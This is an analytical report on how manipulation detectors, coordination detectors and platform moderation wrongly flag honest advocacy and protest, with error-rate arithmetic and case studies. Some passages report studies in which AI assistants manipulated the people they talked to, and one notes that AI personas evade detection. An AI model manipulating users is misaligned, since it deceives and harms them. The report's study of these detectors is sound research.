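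Part of the problem is the threshold. On HateXplain, OpenAI's service scored a hateful post higher than a harmless one about 87 percent of the time, which is fairly good, but it still flagged 41 percent of the harmless posts. A higher threshold would have spared some of them. Customers can usually set their own threshold, but Hartmann and colleagues found that only Perspective gave them detailed advice on setting it. Jigsaw also discourages customers from removing posts without human review. Google's high rates may be deliberate if the company expects a person to check every flag, but a small website that deletes every flagged post would lose a lot of harmless speech.

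### Asking a language model about manipulation

A newer method is to describe manipulation to a language model and ask whether a text or conversation contains it. The reported false positive rates are low, but they were measured on material very different from civic advocacy.

*Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (2025) tested whether language models could recognise AI assistants that were manipulating the people they talked to. The models almost never flagged an honest assistant, but they missed an average of 73 percent of the manipulative ones across eight scenarios. Misses fell to 20 percent when the models gave manipulation scores with a cut-off of 2. A looser test like this will usually flag more honest cases too.

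The detector in *SCI-Defense* (2026) looks for persuasive writing that sellers and websites use to raise their rankings in AI search tools. It wrongly flagged 1.4 percent of Amazon product texts and 0.4 percent of texts from other web domains. It also flagged 1.7 percent of rewrites that only changed the style. The researchers conclude that the detector responds to persuasion. Persuasion is a workable sign of manipulation in a listing for car parts, where a buyer mainly needs the specifications. But a leaflet's whole purpose is to persuade, so the same detector could wrongly flag a far higher share of leaflets.

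In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a language model checked an AI system's replies to people in conversations about public policy for manipulative cues. It found them in 30.3 percent of replies when the researchers had explicitly steered the system towards manipulation, and in 8.8 percent when they had not. The most common cues included appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attempts to malign another group.

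A judge using that list could reasonably mark "before it is too late" as a manipulative cue. But the researchers found that only some cues went with stronger belief change, so a cue is weak evidence that a text has manipulated anyone, even before considering whether the fear was justified.

### Describing rhetoric or removing it

Researchers who build technique detectors can reply that they are being blamed for something they never proposed. The 2023 competition was announced on LINGUIST List, a mailing list for linguists, as a way to help understand what makes a text persuasive. The 2025 organisers describe their data as a resource for research and call persuasion an essential part of political debate. The researchers can also argue that they would not have chosen Martin Luther King to illustrate deception. The 2020 list illustrates repetition with his "I have a dream", and the 2026 definitions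 illustrate appeal to time with a passage from the same speech: "Now is the time to make real the promises of democracy."

On this view, the detector labels the clinic leaflet correctly, because the leaflet does contain an appeal to time. A company that treats the label as a reason for removal is at fault, because its rule is too broad. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) similarly separates whether a text is manipulative from whether that is morally wrong.

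The reply is largely right, because none of these studies documents a platform removing posts over a technique label. The danger this kind of detector poses to leaflets therefore remains hypothetical. Still, the researchers' terms make it easy to go from describing a technique to removing the post. These features were labeled propaganda in the 2020 competition. Loaded language, the most common technique, belongs to a group named "manipulative wording", and Piskorski and colleagues call persuasion a weapon that influencers use to manipulate public opinion.

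Other researchers have already used the labels to study falsehood. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) compares the 2023 techniques with its own list of 48 strategies. It treats appeal to time as equivalent to "urgency" and slogans as a partial match for "call to action". In 2025, Modzelewski and colleagues used the 2023 list to improve disinformation detection, and Piskorski and colleagues cite this work as showing that the list is useful.

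Technique labels may well be useful as one clue among several. A fact-checking organisation could use them to decide which of ten thousand posts to read first. If the clinic leaflet came up, a fact-checker could call the council, learn that the closure is real and leave the leaflet alone. A filter that removes posts based on the label alone does so without anyone checking whether their claims are true.

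## Why can a real grassroots campaign look like a fake one?

The wording of the clinic leaflet could not show whether the closure was real, but the accounts that spread the leaflet might show who was behind it. Platforms therefore also look for groups of accounts that act together. These filters come closer to detecting manipulation than hate speech classifiers do, but they mostly measure coordination, and honest campaigns also have to coordinate, for example to get people to a march at the same time.

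### From a shared link to a suspicious cluster

*Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) surveys the research on such detectors, and its 2026 version covers 125 papers. Most of the methods build a network of accounts. The analyst picks a set of accounts, often the most active ones, and a trace they might share, such as the same link, hashtag or text. A program connects any two accounts that leave the same trace, usually within a set time of each other, and weights the connection by how often this happens. It deletes connections whose weight is below a threshold and groups the remaining accounts into clusters, which a person should inspect. The accounts don't need to have interacted, so the method can expose 50 fake accounts that pretend to be strangers.

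In *Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Disinformation* (2020), Pacheco, Flammini and Menczer applied this method to a million tweets about a Syrian rescue organisation targeted by a Russian-backed smear campaign. They connected two accounts if they had posted texts at least 70 percent alike within ten seconds of each other. An account stayed in the network if it had two such matches, whether with the same account or with different ones.

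Suppose the tenants who want a minimum heating law email 300 supporters a button that posts a ready-made sentence and a link to the petition. Everyone who presses it posts the same text, so the similarity is 100 percent and only the timing matters. If the 300 posts arrive at random over one hour, about half of the accounts will match at least two others within ten seconds, which is enough to keep them in the network. If the posts arrive at random over a day, fewer than one account on average will stay in the network. But if the organisers ask everyone to post at noon to get the petition noticed, the detector will probably catch nearly all of them.

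Pacheco and colleagues name the share button on news websites as a possible source of false positives, because readers who use it post identical text. In the one example they checked, the button on a *New York Times* article had produced only eight tweets in 16 hours, no two in the same minute. Posts from a petition drive are closer together in time because its organisers contact everyone at once.

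A stricter rule would help the tenants. When Pacheco and colleagues required every connected pair to have at least two matches, the network shrank by 60 percent. A single petition drive would disappear from it, and if the tenants repeated the drive a week later, only about one pair of accounts would match twice by chance. But the stricter rule could also miss a sophisticated operator who uses different accounts for different campaigns.

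Other choices make the tenants more likely to be flagged. The time windows in the survey range from one second to more than a week, and a one-day window would connect all 300 supporters to one another. Many detectors also give less weight to popular content, so that two people who share a viral video don't appear coordinated. A link to an obscure petition therefore counts for more than a link to a famous one, which puts small local campaigns at a disadvantage. Mannocci and colleagues write that researchers typically choose their thresholds arbitrarily, and that a threshold suited to one dataset may not suit another.

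The final inspection can also go wrong. Analysts look for signs of automation, bursts of new accounts, negative emotions and repeated text. The tenants' supporters may have new accounts because they joined the platform just for the petition, and they express negative emotions because they are angry about the cold. Analysts may also count their repeated text against them twice, first as evidence of coordination and then as evidence of harm, because some studies treat repetition as a sign that people are trying to fake a consensus.

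### Fake is not the same as harmful

Mannocci and colleagues argue that authenticity and harmfulness are separate dimensions of coordination. Authenticity depends on whether participants represent themselves accurately, while harmfulness depends on what their actions lead to, and all four combinations exist.

| | Mostly harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | Activists who campaign openly for social change | Hate groups that openly promote racism |
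| Inauthentic | Arab Spring protesters who hid their identities from the government | State disinformation spread through fake accounts |

A detector that measures only coordination would pick up all four groups. Mannocci and colleagues also point out that harm is partly a matter of viewpoint. A company facing a boycott may well call it harmful, while the people boycotting it see justified activism.

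Meta's current rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour applies only when false identities are central to the operation and the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or appear authentic. The tenants' petition drive meets neither condition, so removing their accounts under this rule would be a false positive. In 2021 Meta added a separate policy for networks of mostly real users who organise to break its other rules and cause harm.

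The protesters in the lower left of the table are a harder case. They use false names and try to avoid detection, so a literal reading of the rule could include them. An earlier version of the rule also required that the operators primarily seek to manipulate public debate, but the current one does not. These protesters differ from a covert campaign because a false name protects a dissident from the police without making the argument more convincing. A campaign's 50 fake accounts are persuasive because readers believe that 50 people agree.

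The rule can also miss deception by real people. In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok deceived the organisers of a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa by coordinating to reserve tickets they did not plan to use, which inflated the expected turnout. According to Mannocci and colleagues, Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not aim to mislead Facebook's users.

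### Testing detectors on legitimate groups

Two studies from 2020 show how hard it is to tell honest coordination from dishonest coordination. Both used data from Twitter, now X, and the detectors they tested are old.

Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, trained a classifier to recognise the activity of disinformation campaigns, a label close to manipulation. They used more than 160 million tweets from ten campaigns that Twitter had linked to states. For comparison, they used tweets from members of the UK Parliament, members of the US Congress, academic and professional security researchers, and a random set of users. The classifier relied on statistics about six networks, built from patterns such as retweeting or posting the same link within a minute, and not on the meaning of the tweets.

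The researchers first tested the classifier on new activity from groups it had already seen, then on campaigns and communities that were new to it. The second test is closer to what a platform faces. The table gives the precision, the share of flags that were correct.

| Campaigns among the 20 groups in the mix | Activity grouped by | Precision on known groups | Precision on new groups |
|---|---|---|---|
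| 5 | Day | 0.955 | 0.641 |
| 5 | Week | 0.985 | 0.602 |
| 2 | Day | 0.959 | 0.445 |
| 2 | Week | 0.980 | 0.283 |

In the worst case, about seven in ten flags were for legitimate activity. Precision drops when campaigns are rarer because there is more legitimate activity to flag by mistake, although the classifier was also trained on fewer campaigns in that setting. On a real platform, legitimate groups would outnumber campaigns by far more than nine to one. The detector did catch most of the new campaigns' activity, with a recall of 0.877 in its best setting.

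Vargas and colleagues examined the ten days on which the classifier most often mistook a legitimate community for a campaign. They could explain three. On two, members of Congress were reacting to the State of the Union address in February 2019 and, later that month, to the president's declaration of a national emergency. On the third, British MPs were posting about Remembrance Sunday. The other seven days had little coordinated activity, which was of several kinds and had no obvious event behind it.

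Part of the explanation is that each campaign used its own mixture of tactics, which could also change over time. With little in common to detect, the classifier seems to have relied on a crude rule that heavy retweeting signals a legitimate community. Honest groups that coordinate in other ways are then at risk of being flagged. The study included no protest groups, but the researchers expect political activists to behave much like the politicians. If so, a campaign would look most suspicious on its most important day, when all its supporters react to the same council vote.

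In *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020), Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues collected 11 million tweets from the month before the election and compared the 10,782 most active retweeters by which tweets they had shared. They raised the similarity threshold step by step, rather than using a single cut-off, and watched how each cluster changed. The most strongly coordinated communities were small groups of activists and political opponents, not supporters of the main parties.

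One of these groups was Backto60, a campaign for women born in the 1950s who lost out when the state pension age for women rose to match men's. Its most coordinated members were closely connected to one another, rather than being a few leaders with many followers. The more coordinated the group's accounts were, the fewer Twitter had suspended. Nizzoli and colleagues write that this "might indicate an authentic, strongly-coordinated grassroots initiative". They were right to be cautious, since a low suspension rate may only mean that Twitter had not caught anyone.

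Automation didn't separate the groups well either. The researchers found that coordination was almost unrelated to the scores from a tool that estimates whether an account is a bot. Only the group campaigning against a tax known as the loan charge had higher scores overall, and its members may have been real people who used scheduling software or posted enthusiastically.

Newer detectors may well do better than the one from 2020. Some use neural networks designed for network data, and one converts retweet patterns into text for a language model to judge. But according to the survey's 2026 version, researchers still cannot measure detectors' mistakes properly. They often check a detector by judging whether its findings seem plausible, and the public datasets of known campaigns usually cover one platform or one type of coordination. Mannocci and colleagues found that authentic, spontaneous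 and harmless coordination was "completely unstudied". Until researchers understand how ordinary campaigns behave, they cannot reliably estimate how often detectors flag them.

### A protest with one fake host

On 31 July 2018, Facebook disabled the event page for a counter-protest that activists in Washington were preparing against Unite the Right 2, a white nationalist rally planned for August. *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* (Facebook, 2018) explained that a page called Resisters had created the event, and that the people running the page were not who they claimed to be. Resisters was one of 32 pages and accounts that the company removed that day for coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

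Five legitimate pages had joined the event as co-hosts and posted information about transport and locations. About 2,600 users had marked themselves as interested, and more than 600 planned to attend. Facebook said these pages had "unwittingly helped build interest" in the event. It contacted their administrators and began informing the users.

The organisers denied that they had been helping with somebody else's event. One of them, Mark Lance, said the protests had been planned since June, at first offline among activists who knew each other (WPSU, 2018). It is less clear who created the Facebook event. According to DCist, the local organiser Dylan Petrohilos agreed that local groups were not its original hosts. But Gizmodo reported that Petrohilos had named another legitimate group as its creator, and that the group disputed this. Outside analysts at DFRLab listed Resisters as the primary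 host in *#TrollTracker* (2018) and did not suspect any other host of being fake.

Facebook was therefore probably right about the page, but it was wrong to treat the protest as part of the deception. The digital rights group EFF objected that Facebook gave the real organisers no chance to present evidence of their involvement. One organiser told CBS News that turnout might suffer because people were trying to work out what was legitimate. Meta's current rule covers such a case better. When a deceptive network has drawn in authentic groups, the rule allows Meta to remove the people responsible and let the uninvolved groups stay, but doesn't require it to.

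### Two hundred suspended accounts

The second incident involved environmental and Indigenous groups opposed to Coastal GasLink, a gas pipeline through the territory of the Wet'suwet'en Nation in British Columbia. In May 2020 they held an online rally that asked people to flood KKR, a major investor in the pipeline, with emails and phone calls. Four months later, days before a similar planned action, Facebook blocked more than 200 people from posting or sending messages. Follett Hosgood (2020), in *Facebook Disables Hundreds of Accounts Linked to Wet’suwet’en Support Rally*, reported that all of them had posting rights on one of 18 pages that had shared the May event.

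The pages stayed up. One of the organisers said that many of the people blocked had not shared the event or even known about it. Most lost access for three days, and those with earlier suspensions lost it for a week or more.

A Facebook spokesperson said that "our systems mistakenly removed these accounts and content" and that the company had restored them. Facebook did not say what caused the mistake. The groups suspected that a complaint from KKR had led to the suspensions, and Greenpeace said the stated reason was copyright infringement. Facebook told the groups that it had not acted on a third-party complaint, but one organiser found this hard to believe, National Observer reported.

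The notices accused users of posting something that violated other people's rights, not of running fake accounts, so this case doesn't prove that a coordination detector failed. A sociologist interviewed by Follett Hosgood suggested that opponents might have flooded Facebook with false reports, but did not know. The case does show how a penalty can spread through the connections between accounts. Someone who helps run a page can lose their own account over an event they never saw. Mistakes like this can also mislead researchers, because many studies treat the share of suspended accounts in a cluster as a sign that the cluster is harmful.

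### The case for looking at coordination

Despite these problems, a platform that ignored coordination would miss a lot of manipulation. Gleicher reported in October 2019 that Facebook had taken down more than 50 deceptive networks in the previous year. On Twitter, Pacheco and colleagues found accounts promoting what appeared to be different news websites but were identical apart from the address and the name at the top. Each account looks ordinary on its own, so the deception becomes visible only when someone compares a dozen of them.

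AI makes such networks easier to build and harder to detect. An operator once needed staff to write as 500 different people, but a language model can now do this in minutes. Mannocci and colleagues report that AI has imitated authentic behaviour well enough to evade existing detection systems, though they consider its overall effect on online coordination unknown. Platforms have good reason to catch these personas before readers mistake them for a real movement.

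But detectors that search for identical text may increasingly catch the wrong people. A covert operator can use AI to give each persona its own wording, interests and posting times, while the tenants' supporters will keep pressing the same button. The supporters could also use AI to vary their posts, but doing so with ChatGPT to campaign for a ballot measure could break OpenAI's ban on campaign messaging at scale. A platform that lowered its thresholds in response to AI personas would probably catch more honest campaigns and might still miss the operators who varied their texts.

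### What evidence of deception adds

Coordination is a reason to look more closely at a group of accounts, but to conclude that the group is fake, a platform needs evidence that somebody is deceiving people about who is behind it. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector finds 100 tightly coordinated clusters of accounts, 20 of them fake. If the platform removed them all, it would take down 80 real campaigns.

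Now the platform checks whether a single device controls many of the accounts in each cluster. It finds this in 16 of the fake clusters and in four of the real ones, where volunteers may share an office computer. If it removes only those 20 clusters, 80 percent of the removals are correct. It misses four fake networks, but 76 real campaigns keep their accounts.

Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, drew a similar distinction when the company removed the Resisters page. He warned that apparent coordination can be a coincidence and argued that open interaction in a public forum is much weaker evidence than sharing secrets, such as unpublished stolen data. Stamos was discussing how to link separate groups of attackers, but the reasoning also applies to activists who share a public petition link. Even contact with a known Russian troll farm proved little by itself, because Facebook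 had seen authentic political groups interact with the troll farm's content.

Platforms can find such evidence more easily than outside researchers, who usually see only public activity. Mannocci and colleagues found that studies of authenticity rely mostly on signs of automation, which miss human trolls and wrongly implicate bots that openly declare they are bots. They recommend other checks too, such as whether a profile is credible and whether its language and interests stay consistent.

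Some apparent signs of deception are weak too. Facebook officials told reporters that the people behind the accounts removed in 2018 had hidden their identity with private networks and internet phone services. HuffPost pointed out that activists commonly use the same tools, because white supremacists may publish their home addresses and governments may target them. An activist who hides an address is still a real person speaking only for themselves. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation for one person posting as 40 different neighbours.

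## How often do platforms wrongly remove protest and political speech?

A filter can classify 98 percent of honest posts correctly and still be wrong most of the times it acts. This happens when manipulation is so rare that the 2 percent of honest posts it misclassifies outnumber the manipulative posts it catches.

### Why rare manipulation produces many false flags

Suppose a platform hosts 10 million advocacy posts, of which 0.5 percent, or 50,000, are manipulative. Suppose also that its filter catches 90 percent of the manipulative posts, or 45,000, and wrongly flags 2 percent of the 9.95 million honest ones, or 199,000. About 82 percent of the 244,000 flagged posts would then be honest.

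The general formula uses three numbers: the share of posts that are manipulative (the base rate, b), the share of manipulative posts that the filter catches (its recall, r), and the share of honest posts that it wrongly flags (its false positive rate, f).

Share of flags that are wrong = f × (1 − b) / (f × (1 − b) + r × b)

The table applies the formula to 10 million posts and a recall of 90 percent.

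| Manipulative posts | Honest posts wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 45,000 | 199,000 | 82% |
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 45,000 | 19,900 | 31% |
| 10% | 2% | 900,000 | 180,000 | 17% |

The filter in the last row looks better than the one in the first only because there is more manipulation to find. Developers often test classifiers on collections in which half of the texts break the rule, so a classifier that does well in testing can do poorly on a real platform, where far fewer do. If 0.5 percent of posts are manipulative, keeping wrong flags to one in ten means misjudging no more than about one honest post in 2,000.

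These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones for advocacy.

The problem is almost invisible in a filter's accuracy, the share of all posts it judges correctly. The filter in the first row is 98 percent accurate, but one that never flagged anything would be 99.5 percent accurate.

### Meta's estimates of its own mistakes

Meta removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two out of every ten removals may have been mistakes. It gave this estimate in January 2025, when it announced that it would moderate less, and repeated it in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). At two million removals a day, this rate would mean 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes a day.

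The best-known estimate of Meta's mistakes left out its actions against large spam attacks. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* describes spam as content designed to be shared in "deceptive and annoying ways", including coordinated posting from several accounts. Among the labels for which Meta publishes removal figures, spam is probably the closest to manipulation, so the estimate excludes much of the enforcement most relevant to this report.

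Meta then reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) raised the reduction to more than 75 percent. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted that the company had not explained how it calculated the first figure. Over the same months, spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million, and a company that removes half as much will make about half as many mistakes even if its filters are no more accurate.

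In December 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) provided a more useful measure, the company's first worldwide figures for precision, which is the share of removals that were correct. Precision was above 90 percent on Facebook and above 87 percent on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also reported that mistaken removals made up less than 0.1 percent of everything people had posted. That could still be a large number, because people posted hundreds of billions of items in those three months, and 0.1 percent of 200 billion is 200 million.

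The figures have changed little since. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reported a steady rate of mistakes at the end of 2025, apart from a very brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put average precision by the middle of 2026 at about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram.

Meta's error rate may have fallen from between 10 and 20 percent to about 9 percent, but the two estimates don't cover the same removals. The first excluded spam attacks, while the newer measure covers "the majority of enforcement actions", according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). To calculate the newer figure, Meta samples removed items and has people label them again under its rules. Sometimes two people label an item, and a third decides if they disagree. Relabeling should catch most careless removals, but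 not removals that follow an over-broad rule.

An average for a whole platform is also a poor guide to how often protest speech is wrongly removed. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) reports that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of items a quarter for spam but fewer than ten million for violence and incitement. If 92 percent of 400 million spam removals were correct but only half of 8 million incitement removals were, overall precision would still be 91 percent. Meta measures precision separately for different policies when it estimates the number of false positives, and warns against applying the overall figure to a single policy. But the precision figures it announces are averages for Facebook and Instagram.

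The Oversight Board has a similar worry about automation in general. It thinks automation works for a large portion of moderation but often fails in niche situations that are very important. Meta is now using language models for more of this work, and heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* describes internal criticism that the change is happening too fast.

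### Error rates under European law

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires companies to report how accurate their automated moderation is. The many figures they have reported are hard to compare.

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) measures the accuracy of automated actions by the share that the company later reversed. From January to June 2025, this share was 4.1 percent for Facebook and Instagram together. For Facebook posts alone, it ranged from 5.9 percent in Slovenian to 24.7 percent in Maltese, with English at 10.7 percent and Italian at 23.1 percent.

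All 24 languages have a higher rate than the overall figure, which would be impossible if they counted the same things. The overall rate probably includes closed accounts. Facebook closed 109 million accounts in the EU in those six months, mostly by automated means, and restored fewer than one percent of them after complaints. The language figures are therefore more useful for understanding what happens to written posts. Meta calls the measure approximate because some restored items were not mistakes and some mistakes are never reversed.

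EU templates have required platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall since the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first results from eight platforms. The table shows five of those platforms.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
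| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook reports perfect accuracy although it misses nearly half of what breaks its rules, because harmless posts are so numerous that the misses don't change the rounded figure. YouTube probably calculated its recall differently from the other companies, since the number taken literally would mean that its filters catch 15 out of every 10,000 items they should.

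Trujillo and colleagues found other reasons for caution. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave their results by country, although the rules ask for results by language, and X covered just seven of the 24 official languages. Platforms must also send a record of each moderation decision to a public EU database, and these records should match their reports. YouTube reported removing users' content about 30 million times on its own initiative under its own rules, but the database contains about 170,000 such removals. X labelled nearly all its decisions as manual even though it often made them almost instantly.

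If a company reports different counts of its removals in two places, there is little reason to trust its error rate to the second decimal place. The precision figures still have some value, because they show that even by the companies' own estimates, between 0.2 and 14 percent of what these five flag does not break the rules.

### What a successful appeal proves

Figures from appeals are far higher. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems since the law took effect, and the platforms reversed 30 percent of them. That 30 percent is a share of appealed decisions, so it is not an error rate for all moderation decisions.

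Facebook's figures for the first half of 2025 show how large the difference can be. The percentages in the table, calculated from Meta's counts, are approximate because some complaints concern removals from earlier periods.

| Label | Actions | Complaints | Reversed after a complaint | Share of complaints | Share of all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 389,031 | 105,829 | 27% | 1.0% |
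| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 197,216 | 22,804 | 12% | 2.5% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 120,055 | 19,443 | 16% | 2.8% |
| Fact-checked misinformation (shown to fewer people, not removed) | 8,982,386 | 207,579 | 9,303 | 4% | 0.1% |
| Ads about social issues, elections or politics (with Instagram) | 236,684 | 46,245 | 10,653 | 23% | 4.5% |
| Account integrity (closed accounts) | 106,327,442 | 2,840,573 | 556,764 | 20% | 0.5% |

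More than one in four complaints about Facebook's spam removals succeeded, but users complained about fewer than 4 percent of the removals. The error rate for spam would be 27 percent if the removals nobody complained about contained the same proportion of mistakes, and about 1 percent if they contained none. The true rate is probably somewhere in between, but the data are not enough to estimate it more precisely.

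The share of appeals that succeed can overstate the share of removals that were mistaken, because wronged users may be more likely to appeal. Someone who runs a thousand spam accounts has little reason to appeal the loss of one, while a tenant whose petition is removed may be angry enough to do so. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake. Half of the wronged users appeal, as do 5 percent of the others, which makes 95 appeals. If reviewers reverse 40 of the 50 mistakes that were appealed and nothing else, the reversal rate is 42 percent, although only 10 percent of the removals were wrong.

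Counts of successful appeals can also miss wrongful removals, because many people never notice that a post has gone or doubt that anyone will read their complaint, and reviewers can reject justified appeals. Some reversals don't correct an error. According to Meta's *Restored content*, the company restores posts with links it had considered malicious once the links are no longer harmful, which is particularly common with spam.

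The last row, account integrity, is also close to manipulation because it includes Meta's enforcement against fake accounts. After complaints, Meta restored half a percent of the accounts it had closed, or more than 550,000 accounts in six months in the EU alone. Meta doesn't report how many of these belonged to people engaged in politics.

### Independent reviewers disagree with platforms more often

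Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. The European Commission reports that these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. The *Transparency Report* (2026) of one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, gives detailed figures on more than 10,000 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026 about platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

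In 7,378 of those decisions, the platform never handed over the content, so the Centre found for the user by default. Platforms lost 88 percent of the time if these defaults are counted, but the cases in which the Centre reviewed the post are more informative. They include nearly 600 removals, and the Centre disagreed with 52 percent of them, judging mainly by the platforms' own rules. It overturned 35 of 77 removals for hate speech and 12 of 20 for violence and crime. It reviewed only 12 removals for misinformation and appears to have upheld them all.

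These users cared enough to take their dispute to an outside body, and the platforms handed over the posts in only about a third of the cases. The 52 percent is therefore not an estimate of how often platforms err overall. But when a platform and an independent reviewer applied the same rules to the same post, they disagreed about half the time, which suggests that precision in contested cases is closer to 50 percent than to the 96 percent Facebook reports.

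The Centre overturned platforms' decisions even more often, in 63 percent of cases, when someone complained about a post the platform had left up. Critics who want fewer removals and critics who want more can each cite one of these figures.

### A test during the Australian referendum

Researchers can avoid the bias in appeals by starting from posts rather than complaints. Reset.Tech Australia's *Is political content over- or under-moderated?* did this, examining Facebook, TikTok and X posts for the Yes and No sides of Australia's 2023 referendum on the Voice, a proposed body that would have advised parliament on behalf of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people.

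The test looked for both over-moderation, where a platform inappropriately removed, demoted or labelled a post, and under-moderation, where it failed to act on a misleading post that broke its guidelines. Under-moderation included leaving up such posts about the electoral process after the platform became aware of them.

Over-moderation ranged from 0.25 percent on Facebook to 2 percent on X. The researchers think even these figures are too high, because their methods tend to overestimate it. Under-moderation was far more common. Between 75 and 100 percent of the misinformation escaped moderation, depending on the platform and subject. The researchers found only limited evidence of bias toward either side.

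This is the best evidence that wrongful moderation of political posts may be uncommon, but it comes from one referendum in a stable, English-speaking democracy and covers political content in general rather than calls to protest. Posts were labeled mostly as misinformation. A platform that fails to act on three-quarters of the misinformation it should act on is lenient, so it would be surprising if it also removed many honest posts. The same platforms might behave differently during an uprising, when they are removing more.

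An error rate of 2 percent is not necessarily small. It matches the higher error rate in the calculation above, where 82 percent of flags were wrong. If recall were 25 percent instead of 90, that share would rise to 94 percent. This is only an illustration, because the test did not measure a filter's precision, but it shows that a filter can leave up nearly all honest posts even though most of the political posts it flags are honest.

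### When mistakes arrive all at once

Averages can also hide clusters of mistakes around a single event. In October 2020, Nigerians protested against the Special Anti-Robbery Squad (SARS), a police unit notorious for violence and corruption. Facebook and Instagram marked some of their posts as "False Information", including an image of a bloodied Nigerian flag that had become a symbol of the shooting of protesters. The government was calling reports of the killings fake news, so many people suspected that it had influenced Facebook's fact-checkers.

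Techdirt's *Removing Nigerian Police Protest Content Due To Confusion With COVID Misinfo Rules* reproduces Facebook's explanation of how it wrongly labeled images from the #EndSARS protests. A fact-checking partner had debunked a doctored image about the SARS virus. Facebook's software looks for copies of debunked images and puts the same warning on them. An error linked the doctored image to a different one, so the software began matching copies of that image too, and eventually matched images from the protests.

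Facebook said it had wrongly applied misinformation warnings, but it described no removals. It apologised and took the warnings off. One bad entry was enough to cause the error, even if no person or classifier misread the protesters' words. The warnings harmed the protesters in the days when they most needed people to believe them, but a quarterly average would barely reflect such an episode.

Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) documents 1,050 removals and other restrictions on Facebook and Instagram in October and November 2023, nearly all of them affecting peaceful support for Palestinians. In many of these cases, Meta labelled the content as spam, and it repeatedly removed comments such as "Free Palestine" and "Ceasefire Now" on that basis. A short slogan that thousands of people post under thousands of pictures resembles bulk posting, which may explain the label, but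 this is a guess.

Human Rights Watch collected its 1,050 cases by publicly asking people to send in examples, so it could not say how many similar comments stayed up. The cases show that wrongful removals happened repeatedly and in many countries, but they cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

### Two slogans before the Oversight Board

In July 2022, a Facebook user posted a caricature of Iran's supreme leader with the slogan "marg bar Khamenei", which literally means "death to Khamenei". Meta removed the post under its rule against violence and incitement. In *Iran Protest Slogan* (2023), the Oversight Board found that Iranians use the phrase to mean something closer to "down with Khamenei" and that the post was not a credible threat.

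Meta restored the post after the Board selected the case, but as a newsworthy exception to the rule. The Board thought no exception was necessary because the post had not broken the rule. Under Meta's reading, the original removal was correct and would not lower the company's precision, but under the Board's, it was a false positive, as was every similar removal of a slogan that Iranian protesters had chanted for years.

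The removal of the Colombian marchers' chant counts as wrongly suppressed protest, but not as a filter error, because the chant broke the hate speech rule as written.

Neither decision shows how common such removals are, because the Board picks its cases for their importance and each decision depends on the particular posts involved. The Dangerous Speech Project's *Content Moderation Needs Auditing at Scale, Starting with Israel and Palestine* compares public criticism of individual removals to looking at a few drops in an ocean. It also points out that the Board has no authority to demand data on Meta's moderation as a whole.

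### The number that nobody outside can count

Nobody outside the platforms knows how many lawful advocacy posts they remove as manipulation. To count them, an outsider would need to see the removed posts, learn which rule the platform applied to each, pick out the advocacy and check whether it was honest.

Researchers can't use the EU database to measure how often platforms wrongly remove political speech, because they can't see the posts. The eight platforms sent it 630 million records in the second half of 2025, but Trujillo and colleagues explain that these contain only information about each decision, such as its grounds and whether it was automated. They don't include the post or allow anyone to trace it. A researcher can learn that a platform removed something under its own rules on a certain day, but not whether it was a petition or an advertisement for fake watches.

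Tracking which public posts disappear isn't a much better way to measure wrongful removals. The Dangerous Speech Project describes a Danish study of Facebook comments in which the researchers could not tell whether a moderator or the user had deleted a comment. Demotion is even harder to observe than removal.

Even access to a company's internal data may not show how often it wrongly removes speech. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR to review how it had moderated content in Israel and Palestine in May 2021, and gave it some of the relevant data. BSR wrote that there was no "ground truth" for how much content Meta should have removed, because nobody had measured how much rule-breaking content each country produced. Without that base rate, a high number of removals could mean that the filter removed too much or that people posted a lot of incitement.

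Companies could better estimate how often they wrongly remove protest and political speech, since they hold the removed posts and already label samples of them. But Meta's published counts sort removals by the rule a post supposedly broke, not by its author's purpose, so a wrongly removed petition and a wrongly removed holiday photo each count as one false positive. Sometimes the cause of a mistake is also unclear, as with the suspended Wet'suwet'en supporters.

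## How often do AI assistants refuse to help with protest, and what triggers it?

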